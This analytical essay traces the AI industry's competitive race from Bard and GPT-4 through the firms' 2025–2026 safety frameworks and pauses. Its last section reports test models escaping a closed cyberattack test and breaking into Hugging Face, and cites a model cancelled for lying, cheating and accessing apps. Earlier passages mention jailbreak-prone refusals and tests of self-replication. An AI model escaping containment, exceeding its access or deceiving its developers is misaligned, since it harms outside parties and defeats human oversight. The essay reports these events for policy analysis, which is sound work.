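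In a promotional video, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had photographed one in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on February 8, the same day Google held an event in Paris that failed to impress investors. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% and the company lost $100 billion in market value, as Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

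The fall in Alphabet's share price is the best evidence that investors cared about the chatbot race. It is much weaker evidence that they forced Google into it, because they were reacting to something Google had already done. It also suggests that they punished a poor response at least as readily as a late one. Dean had warned in December that language models make things up, but Google failed to catch a false statement in an advertisement that it had weeks to prepare and could have checked with a web search.

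Staff were unhappy too. "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," one employee wrote in an internal message group in February. Nearly 7,000 colleagues saw the note, and many agreed. At a company-wide meeting on March 2, employees questioned Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, about a demonstration they considered "demoralizing," according to Mollman (2023). Google answered that Bard was a companion, not search.

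Shortly before the release, Google asked employees to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third that its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. She replied that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

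The two accounts differ over who decided, but in both the reviewers said Bard wasn't ready and Google released it anyway. How much that matters depends partly on how often reviewers object. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, described ethical AI work as being "literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". If reviewers call every product unready, a company that never overruled them would never release anything. Some employees also thought Google had tested Bard enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Google's defence would be stronger if it had said which of the problems raised by reviewers it had fixed before the launch.

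Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on March 21. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" and that, in one such case, Bard produced an answer calling Google a monopoly and saying the government should break it up.

A month later, on April 20, Pichai merged Google's two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had until then worked on separate models. He put Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, in charge of the new Google DeepMind and made Dean the company's chief scientist. In an interview with Time earlier that year, Hassabis had urged competitors to be more cautious. His new laboratory built Gemini, which Google released in December. With the merger, Google responded to competition by pooling its researchers and computers, which saved effort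 and didn't require it to lower any standard.

### What Google could have done differently

Competition forced Google to do something. By January 2023, ChatGPT was answering questions people used to ask Google, and Microsoft was about to put a similar product into Bing. If Google had announced that it would keep LaMDA unreleased for another two years, it would have risked its main business and probably lost more of its researchers. By April, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its devices, which would have moved users to Bing whether or not they preferred it.

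Google could still choose the date, the form of the release and the checks before it. It had set its May conference as the deadline for the reassigned teams, so it could have announced Bard there and spent the extra three months on the product and the advertisement. Waiting would have meant a spring of headlines about Microsoft's lead, but Google got those headlines anyway.

Brin warned the Stanford students against this sort of hurry in the same talk in which he regretted Google's timidity about chatbots. He had tried to sell Google Glass, a computer worn like glasses, before it was ready. He said that once a company has shown off an unfinished product, expectations and expenses rise until it has to deliver by a certain time, and it never gets the time it needs. Google put itself in that position in February 2023 by announcing a chatbot that the public could not use for another six weeks.

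Google was more careful about the form of the release. It kept Bard separate from its search engine, put users on a waiting list and ran the chatbot on a smaller version of LaMDA. OpenAI had taken fewer precautions of this kind with ChatGPT. Pichai told Hard Fork that he had put a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, because he didn't want to release a more capable model before Google could handle it well. He also said Google could have brought some of its products to market earlier. Google could therefore hold back in some respects while it competed, which makes it harder to argue that competition left it no choice about its other decisions.

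Google's decision to launch Bard before dealing with its reviewers' objections is the hardest to defend. Dealing with them would have delayed Bard by another month, and Bard was not winning many people over. The Hard Fork interview even opened with a question about the muted reaction. Google's best defence is that it had to release a chatbot to learn what people would ask one. Pichai gave the need for users' feedback as a reason for the launch, but Google could have got that feedback from the 500,000 people it had considered in December. Google also had enough staff to test properly. It added nearly 34,000 employees in 2022, when OpenAI employed a few hundred people.

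### How large the threat proved

Google's search revenue grew from $42.6 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to $49.4 billion in the third quarter of 2024, according to Axios' *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products* (2024), and reached $63.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet's finance chief, quoted by PPC Land, called that the company's twelfth quarter in a row of double-digit revenue growth, so the run began in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that search revenue was still growing by 17% a year.

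ChatGPT did take some of Google's searches. Infinity Compliance's *Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as ‘AI now driving real business’* quotes the portfolio manager Daniel Morgan, who wrote in a note on the third quarter of 2025 that Google's losses of search share to ChatGPT "have moderated". But Google's search revenue in that quarter was $56.6 billion. Bing, the competitor that had prompted the February announcement, still had about 3% of the market eight months after its relaunch.

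These numbers may show that Google's later products saved its business, but Bard probably did not. Google kept Bard out of search, and the chatbot met a muted reception when it opened, a little over three months before the run of growth began. Google was in no hurry to change search either. In Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), Pichai says that AI Mode, the version of search that works like a chatbot, had not existed a year earlier, and that links to websites would always remain part of search. Google therefore took more than two years to put a full chatbot into its most valuable product, and lost little money because of the delay.

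Nobody at Google could have known this in December 2022, and it would be unfair to judge the decision as if they had. But they did know that Google had over 90% of the market, that people rarely change search engines, and that the company had made an operating profit of $18 billion in three months. In September 2023 Pichai told Wired that it wasn't clear Google would have done as well by launching first, and that the order "really won't matter in the next five to 10 years". If he was right that being months late did not matter, a few more weeks of testing in March wouldn't have mattered either.

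### Pressure, origin and alternatives

Google was more clearly under real pressure than any firm discussed so far. ChatGPT was on the market and growing before Google changed anything, whereas OpenAI had acted on a rumour and Microsoft on a hope of gain. Google lost $100 billion in market value only after it announced Bard, so the loss can't have been a reason for the announcement, but it had added to the pressure by the March release.

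Google also did little to create that pressure. It had published the research that made ChatGPT possible, and its reluctance to release products had driven away some of the people who then competed with it, but neither amounts to starting a race. If anything, Google had delayed one by holding back for years, whatever its motives.

The claim that Google had no choice is only partly right. Competition forced it to release a chatbot, and sooner than it would have liked. But Google could have taken longer and tested the chatbot more, and its own plans in December included most of the work this required. OpenAI's launch explains why Google needed a product to show in 2023, but not why it decided within weeks that a score of 80 or 85% on fairness might be good enough, when its new competitor had perhaps two million users and no income from them.

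## Did OpenAI know that releasing GPT-4 would speed up its rivals?

By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it had seen how Google responded to ChatGPT. Within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google had reassigned staff, set up a faster review for AI products and announced a chatbot. OpenAI's executives could fairly say that they hadn't expected this in November, but for GPT-4 the company had asked for a prediction in advance. In a short section on "Acceleration" in the system card, the safety report released with GPT-4, OpenAI describes recruiting forecasters to estimate how different ways of releasing the model would affect the rest of the industry, and reports some of their predictions.

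This is better evidence of foresight than anything on the earlier decisions, because OpenAI published it on the day of the release. Altman and Amodei explained their 2022 decisions only after ChatGPT had succeeded.

### Acceleration risk and the forecasters

Most of the GPT-4 system card deals with harm that the model itself could do, such as giving false information or advice on planning an attack. The card also discusses "acceleration risk", OpenAI's term for the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and shortens AI timelines, meaning the time left before much more capable systems arrive. This risk depends on how other firms respond, so it would have remained even if GPT-4 had refused every dangerous request. A footnote quotes OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate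 safety precautions" and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first.

Steven Adler led the work on GPT-4's deployment from shortly before training ended until the first approvals for early users. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that when another developer allowed some use of its model without a particular safeguard, OpenAI considered that when deciding whether to allow it too. Each firm can argue, often correctly, that it adds little harm because customers can already get the same thing elsewhere. If every firm argues this way, the safeguards disappear one at a time. Adler was talking about rules on content, but a firm can reason the same way about how long to test a model before releasing it.

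OpenAI chose its forecasters by their measured record in forecasting competitions. Adler called them superforecasters, the usual name for people who do unusually well in these contests. Their job was to predict how changes to the release, including its timing, its publicity and how OpenAI made money from it, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration. OpenAI hasn't published the questions, but one might have been how likely Google was to release a comparable model within a year if GPT-4 came out in March, and how likely if it came out in September. The difference between the two answers would be an estimate of the delay's effect.

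According to OpenAI, the forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI added that recent releases had shown the limits of quiet publicity, especially when a product offered new abilities that were easy to use. This almost certainly refers to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched so quietly that many of its own employees missed it.

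OpenAI also studied GPT-4's effect on international stability. It concluded that the model would affect other countries mostly by increasing demand there for competing products. It listed structural factors that could speed up AI development further, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and the know-how that scientists pass to one another. OpenAI described its approach to forecasting acceleration as experimental.

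OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker with "acceleration forecasting." Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and, according to 80,000 Hours, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, risking millions of dollars in equity.

### When did OpenAI ask?

The card doesn't date the forecasts, so it's unclear when "a further six months" would have begun. The forecasters compared the publicity for GPT-4 with the publicity for GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT would have been a more natural comparison after its release on November 30, 2022, which suggests the question was written before then. Adler's account also suggests an earlier date, since he commissioned the panel while he was leading the deployment and handed that work over before the full launch. So OpenAI probably put its questions to the forecasters in the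 second half of 2022 and added the remark about recent releases afterwards.

If that is right, some people at OpenAI were studying how a launch might speed up rivals at about the same time that others were preparing ChatGPT in two weeks. Nobody has described a similar forecast for ChatGPT. The company seems to have thought of acceleration as a problem for its strongest model, but Google reacted to ChatGPT, which was an easier way to use a weaker one.

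It would also mean that the forecasters gave their advice when OpenAI still planned to release GPT-4 in January 2023. Six months from then would have been July, while six months from the actual release would have been September.

### How long OpenAI waited, and for what

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in mid-March 2023, a little over seven months later. The current GPT-4 system card gives acceleration risk as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. An earlier version, quoted in online discussions, gave the period as eight months. It also seems to have lacked a footnote saying that OpenAI had begun some safety work earlier, for example by testing versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI probably corrected the figure and added the footnote to account for the remaining time. The two-month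 difference doesn't change the argument, but both figures are in circulation.

It is harder to tell how much of the wait was because of rivals. In August 2022, GPT-4 was a raw text predictor that even OpenAI's staff found hard to direct. Adler remembered people wondering at first whether making models larger had stopped working. The company then had to tune the model to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Adler, had tested GPT-4 before its release, first as an invited customer and then as one of the outsiders OpenAI asked to attack it. He recalled that a version meant to refuse dangerous requests did so when he asked how to kill as many people as possible, but answered after a trivial change to the wording. Adler agreed that the refusals were "very brittle" at that stage, and said that in November OpenAI hadn't considered GPT-4 ready.

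The months of work made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content, according to OpenAI's measurements. The company also had more than 50 outside experts test the model in fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear risk. OpenAI would have needed to do most of this work even without competitors.

Safety research does not stop a release from speeding up rivals. According to Adler, there was a "pretty big schism" inside OpenAI over GPT-4. Some staff cared mainly about whether people could use the model to do harm, which testing could help to answer. Others worried that releasing it would be "the firing gun at the starting line". For them, more testing would not help, because even a perfectly safe GPT-4 would start the same race. Only delaying the release could help with that. GPT-4 missed its January target by about two months, which might have been a concession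 to the second group, but there is no evidence of this, and ChatGPT's overloaded servers would explain the delay equally well. OpenAI also released ChatGPT during the same seven months, so if it was holding GPT-4 back partly to avoid stirring up its rivals, it undid most of the benefit.

### What the card leaves out

OpenAI published the direction of the effects the forecasters predicted, but not their size. The forecasters might have predicted that a six-month delay would cut the chance of a rival launch from 60% to 20%, or from 60% to 58%, and OpenAI could have described either as a reduction. It also didn't publish the number of forecasters, how much they agreed, what indicators they were predicting, or whether they had used GPT-4 before answering. It named two measures the forecasters expected to reduce acceleration and left out the others. It listed the commercial form of the release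 as one of three example features, but reported no finding on it.

The most important omission is OpenAI's reason for the decision. OpenAI partly explained why it didn't rely on quiet publicity, by pointing out that ChatGPT had shown that a useful product spreads without any, but it gave no reason for rejecting the six-month delay. That omission is more conspicuous because, if publicity has little effect on how fast a product spreads, the release date matters more.

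OpenAI could have given respectable reasons for not delaying. Altman believed that society adapts better to frequent small steps than to rare large ones, and six more months of private work would have made the next step larger. OpenAI also wrote that the release balanced the risks against the benefits of useful applications and learning from users. The forecast that a delay would reduce acceleration was not a recommendation to delay, and the forecasters had apparently not been asked to weigh these benefits.

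The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 would help slow rivals, which weakens the common defence that waiting is pointless because rivals will get there anyway. If they had expected other firms to move just as fast while GPT-4 stayed private, they should have predicted that a delay would have no effect. They could have been wrong, and outsiders can't check how confident they were without their numbers.

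OpenAI didn't take the quieter option either. It demonstrated GPT-4 in a live broadcast and announced customers that included Morgan Stanley and Duolingo. It was more careful with access, making developers join a waiting list and holding back the model's ability to interpret images, but anyone who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT could use GPT-4 that day.

### What rivals did in 2023

Later events show whether competition spread, and their dates show how much of it could have been a response to GPT-4. They can't prove the forecast right, because OpenAI didn't delay the release and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had.

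| Date in 2023 | Event | Already under way before March 14? |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Meta offers its LLaMA models to approved researchers; the weights leak online about a week later | Yes |
| March 9 | Elon Musk incorporates xAI | Yes |
| March 14 | Anthropic opens Claude to customers | Yes; Anthropic had a working version in 2022 |
| March 14 | Google announces an API for its language model PaLM | Yes; it came out the same day |
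| March 16 | Baidu, the Chinese search company, presents Ernie Bot | Yes; Baidu had promised it in February |
| March 23 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT plugins | Almost certainly |
| July 18 | Meta releases the weights of Llama 2 for commercial use | Partly; training began in January |
| September 25 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic | No sign of it |
| October 27 | Google reportedly agrees to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic | Partly; it had invested about $300 million earlier |

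Nearly everything that happened in March was planned before GPT-4 came out. Baidu had announced Ernie Bot on February 7, the day Microsoft launched the new Bing, and kept to its date although the product wasn't finished. Its chief executive, Robin Li, showed recorded demonstrations and admitted that the chatbot was not perfect, and Baidu's shares fell as he spoke. Google announced its API a few hours before GPT-4 came out, so it can't have built the API in response. Claude and xAI owe more to ChatGPT, or to older rivalries, than to anything OpenAI did in March.

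So if a single event started the competition, it happened in November 2022. Adler described what happened after GPT-4's release, and gave Nadella's remark about making Google dance as an example of the commercial motives that followed. But Nadella said that in February 2023, before the release. The remark is still connected to GPT-4, because the new Bing was already running on it.

GPT-4 itself probably contributed to the competition by raising the standard that rivals had to meet. On a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI reported a score of 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best model from outside the company. In a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom tenth. A rival that had caught up with ChatGPT was now well behind again. When Google announced Gemini in December, it compared its largest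 model with GPT-4 test by test.

Investment later in 2023 also fits this explanation. A company needed far more computing power to match GPT-4 than to match ChatGPT, and Anthropic got it from Amazon and Google. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 figure. That increase can't all be attributed to GPT-4, because Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed their much larger partnership in January, and investors were excited about ChatGPT before they had heard of GPT-4. No published figure separates the two models' effects on investment.

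Meta had been training Llama 2 since January, so the model itself was not a reaction to GPT-4, but the terms of its release may have been. Meta had restricted the first LLaMA to researchers. In July, four months after GPT-4 came out, it let businesses use Llama 2 for free. Giving a model away is a natural choice for a company that can't sell the best one, but it is unclear whether Meta would have done so without GPT-4.

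OpenAI's prediction about demand abroad has proved reasonably accurate. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, where Alibaba presented its own chatbot in April and many others followed. But the prediction wasn't very bold, since Baidu had announced its chatbot five weeks before the GPT-4 system card came out.

OpenAI also sped things up itself by announcing plugins nine days after GPT-4. Plugins let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services, for example to book travel. OpenAI gave them to a small group first and could argue that a careful trial was the responsible way to introduce them. But a company worried about acceleration might have waited longer before giving its chatbot new abilities.

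### The call for a pause

In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, quoted OpenAI's February statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of computing power. It responded, "We agree. That point is now." It also said that governments should make the laboratories stop if they wouldn't do so quickly themselves.

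The forecasters considered a six-month delay in releasing GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained, while the letter proposed a six-month pause in training stronger models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter didn't ask anyone to withdraw products or to halt AI research in general. Under the pause, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 and its rivals could have kept trying to match it, but any firm trying to surpass it would have had to stop.

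More than 1,100 people signed early on. Fortune (2023) listed Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* also named Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio. Three DeepMind researchers signed too.

No frontier firm paused as the letter had asked. Microsoft and Google didn't respond to early requests for comment, but Pichai said on the Hard Fork podcast at the end of March that the concerns deserved to be heard, and that he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. Yann LeCun of Meta said he disagreed with the letter's premise. In April, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some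 time.

Altman's answer is odd given the card. If OpenAI had no plans to train a stronger model for some time, it could have promised the six-month pause without giving up much. A formal promise would have had more effect than a remark at a conference, because rivals could have pointed to it and OpenAI would have been embarrassed to break it. It would also have tested whether Google was willing to do the same with Gemini. The pause did have a drawback for OpenAI, since competitors could have used the time to catch up with GPT-4, and a promise that nobody else joined would have given them an advantage later. But OpenAI had written two weeks earlier that it was worried about racing, and a promise would have been an easy way to act on that worry.

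Musk's motives for signing are easier to question. He had incorporated xAI on March 9, and the letter is dated March 22. In April the press reported that he was buying thousands of GPUs and recruiting researchers. He announced the company in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. A new company with no model of its own could have trained models up to GPT-4's level during the pause, so the terms suited him. Mostaque, whose company had publicly released Stable Diffusion's weights the previous summer, was in a similar position.

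Musk may still have been sincere. A person can want everybody to stop, expect that they won't, and prepare to compete in the meantime, and Musk had been warning about AI for years before he had a company to protect. But he gave up nothing by signing, so his signature is weak evidence of what he would have done if the others had agreed. It also gave the letter's critics an easy reason to dismiss it, which was unfair to signatories such as Bengio who weren't starting a rival laboratory.

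### Does OpenAI deserve credit for publishing the forecast?

OpenAI asked forecasters with a proven record, rather than its own executives, how releasing GPT-4 would affect its rivals, and it published their answer in the card even though the answer made its decision look worse. Critics would have much less evidence without the card. Neither Microsoft nor Google is known to have done the same. Microsoft published no estimate of how the new Bing would affect other firms' safety standards, and its chief executive was looking forward to its effect on them. Google's internal documents from that winter, as far as reporters have described them, dealt with the risks to Google and its users.

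OpenAI deserves credit for commissioning the forecast and publishing it. There is also a practical reason to give that credit. If a company gets more blame for ignoring a forecast it commissioned than its rivals get for never commissioning one, the next company will either not commission a forecast or not publish it.

OpenAI deserves only limited credit for publishing the forecast. It did so when it released the model, so the public learned that the company had considered the question too late to argue for waiting. The published summary also contained no numbers, which gives outsiders little to hold the company to. Whether the board saw the forecast earlier isn't public. Toner and her co-authors thought that ChatGPT had overshadowed GPT-4's system card. On acceleration in particular, the problem is that OpenAI released the model despite the warning without explaining why.

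OpenAI also withheld nearly all the technical details of GPT-4, including its size, training data and computing power, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. This was a sharp change from GPT-3, whose size OpenAI had published. The secrecy could be consistent with the concern about acceleration, since the details would have helped rivals copy the model, but it also protected OpenAI's lead. The same reasoning does not apply to the forecast's details, such as how many superforecasters OpenAI had consulted, because they would not have helped a competitor build a better chatbot.

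### Foresight and the six-month alternative

OpenAI put pressure on Google without expecting to when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it knew that a release could speed up its rivals, because it had seen that happen and its own forecasters had told it that waiting would reduce the effect. It couldn't have known how large the effect would be, and the forecasters may have thought it was small. But OpenAI had the effect estimated before the release, so the company can't call it unforeseen. OpenAI is therefore more responsible for whatever GPT-4 added to the race than for the much larger push that ChatGPT gave it.

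OpenAI could also have delayed the release by six months. By March 2023, it had Microsoft's new investment, the most popular chatbot in the world and income from subscriptions. Its own tests showed GPT-4 far ahead of every published model. Claude was new and Bard had not yet opened to the public. None of OpenAI's competitors had released a model as strong as GPT-4 by September, when the delay would have ended, though OpenAI couldn't be sure of that in March. It might have lost some customers and researchers while it waited, but that wouldn't have threatened the company.

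OpenAI could also have used a few more weeks to start further tests on the final version of GPT-4. It had let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather resources on its own. The testers found that it couldn't do so effectively, but they had only earlier versions of the model and couldn't train it further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a reliable judgement would need tests on the final version.

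The strongest argument against waiting is that OpenAI no longer had sole control of GPT-4. Microsoft had been offering the model through Bing since February 7, so if only OpenAI had delayed, the public could still have used GPT-4 there, though not from OpenAI. For the six-month delay to work, OpenAI would have had to persuade Microsoft to wait as well, and it had already advised Microsoft once to go slowly.

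## When did firms begin to say they could not slow down alone, and what have they done since?

Early on, some of the executives who set the pace enjoyed the competition. In February 2023 Nadella looked forward to making Google "dance". Altman was still cheerful about new rivals in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. He wrote on X that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. OpenAI's own system card for GPT-4 had described this kind of response as a danger.

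Firms began to argue early in the competition that none of them could slow down alone. Pichai made a version of this argument when he responded to the open letter of March 2023 by saying that a pause would need governments. Later, firms began to account for their rivals' behaviour in their own safety rules.

### Rivals enter the safety rules

A frontier firm's safety framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the firm will require before training or releasing such a model. Anthropic wrote the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In a footnote added to the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised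 in that case to admit how large the overall risk was and to press the American government for regulation.

Google followed in February 2025, when it warned in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". That same month Brin told the staff working on Gemini that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". A.G.I., or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

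OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a new edition of its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

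All three clauses put into writing an argument Adler had encountered inside OpenAI, that a safeguard does little good once customers can get the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI's conditions are real limits, because a firm that had to announce each relaxation in public would hesitate to make one. But a promise to stay somewhat stricter than a careless rival lets that rival set the standard. If the rival kept loosening its safeguards, OpenAI could keep loosening its own and still meet the condition.

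The clauses also cover only what each firm may do when someone else releases something reckless. None of the three firms explains what it owes the others when its own release prompts them to speed up, as OpenAI's did in November 2022.

### OpenAI's own code red

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. At the start of December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, three years after Google had declared its own. He wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", told employees to concentrate on improving the chatbot, and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, before mid-December.

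Unlike the 2022 rumour about Anthropic, this pressure came from a product already on the market, and people could switch to Gemini 3 in a minute. But OpenAI had helped to create the pressure, since ChatGPT had pushed Google to build Gemini. The memo is weaker evidence about safety because, as the press described it, Altman wanted a faster, more reliable and more personal product, and did not ask anyone to skip tests. Within a fortnight, he also said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's numbers less than the company had feared. Google's search business had likewise turned out to be sturdier than it looked in December 2022.

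### Anthropic removes its pledge

Anthropic went furthest. In February 2026 it removed from its 2023 policy a promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough in time. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

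Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the means to do safety research. It still promised to publish regular risk reports, to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Those last two conditions leave a lot to its own judgement. A promise to stop regardless of what others did was also more useful to outsiders than a promise to stop only when in the lead, because a rival could rely on it.

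Anthropic repeated the argument later in the year. It said a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't bring about the wider public deliberation that was missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes this passage second-hand.

The table sets each statement beside what the same firm did in 2022 and 2023.

| Statement | Does it name who created the pressure? | What the firm did in 2022–2023 |
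|---|---|---|
| Nadella, February 2023: "we made them dance" | Yes, Microsoft itself | Launched the new Bing to provoke Google |
| Altman, January 2025: "legit invigorating" | Yes, DeepSeek | Released ChatGPT with no popular rival on the market |
| Google's framework, February 2025 | No, only other organisations | Released Bard over its reviewers' objections |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | No, only "another frontier AI developer" | Released GPT-4 despite a forecast that waiting would slow the race |
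| Altman, December 2025: "code red" | Google, whose own hurry dated from ChatGPT | Prompted Google's code red |
| Kaplan, February 2026: "competitors are blazing ahead" | No, only competitors | Kept Claude private until after ChatGPT |
| Amodei, November 2026: "being ahead also accelerates the field" | Partly, since it includes Anthropic | As above |

Only Nadella gave his own company full credit for the pressure, and he was boasting. Anthropic has the strongest grounds to complain about competitors, because it did wait in 2022. It is also the only firm in the table whose chief executive has admitted that its success makes the others go faster.

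### Being unable to afford it, and doing no good by it

When firms explain why they can't slow down, they tend not to separate two claims. The first is that waiting would lose the firm so many customers, staff or investors that it couldn't carry on. The second is that waiting wouldn't make the world safer, because rivals would build the same thing at about the same time.

A firm may say that it could not survive a delay, or that a delay would achieve nothing, and either claim can be true without the other. A company with tens of billions of dollars in the bank can easily afford a delay and still be right that it would achieve nothing. A company close to bankruptcy might not survive a delay that would have done a lot of good. The evidence for the first claim is the firm's money and its hold on its customers, and the evidence for the second is how rivals would behave.

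Only the first claim, if true, would show that a race was imposed on a firm. Kaplan made only the second in his remark about not helping anyone, though his reference to competitors blazing ahead can easily be taken to imply the first as well. OpenAI could hardly have made either claim when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, because it was able to wait and its own forecasters expected a delay to reduce acceleration.

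A reader's comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post, puts the second claim in numbers. Suppose AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and only a 60% chance if any other firm does. Then Anthropic makes things worse by stopping alone, even though a 20% chance of disaster is appalling, because a less careful firm would build it instead. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the gap between the two numbers, and every firm is inclined to believe that its own odds are better. The argument also treats the rivals' speed as fixed.

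That second assumption is the most open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing, Anthropic induces others to race. Amodei accepts part of this. In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that a leading company can pull others towards good practice more strongly but also speeds up the field, which he calls a real tension. If leading makes rivals faster, slowing down should make them at least a little slower.

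In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave another reason for not having slowed down earlier. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point, since a chatbot that can't act on its own can't show how an agent goes wrong. But this is hard to reconcile with his stated reason for holding Claude back in 2022, that an arms race would leave too little time for safety. If he was already worried about time, a few extra months in 2023 would have been worth something, even if the best experiments weren't yet possible.

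### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the models escaped the closed test, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of material that would help them complete the test.

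On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Smaller runs continued. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) instead describes a two-week pause in testing, and adds that some of the largest planned training runs were still on hold. OpenAI didn't tell Reuters when the slowdown had begun.

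Altman, whose firm had started the rush of 2022, wrote that day that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". He accepted that one company's restraint was not enough, but did not treat that as a reason for OpenAI to carry on.

The pause was probably not pure restraint, though. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, catching its officials unawares, and OpenAI had to repair its testing systems whatever its competitors were doing. The pause also had little visible effect on OpenAI's products. Two weeks after announcing it, OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, which confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework and set out the safeguards the model needed for release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, and two more GPT-6 models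 followed within the month. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed".

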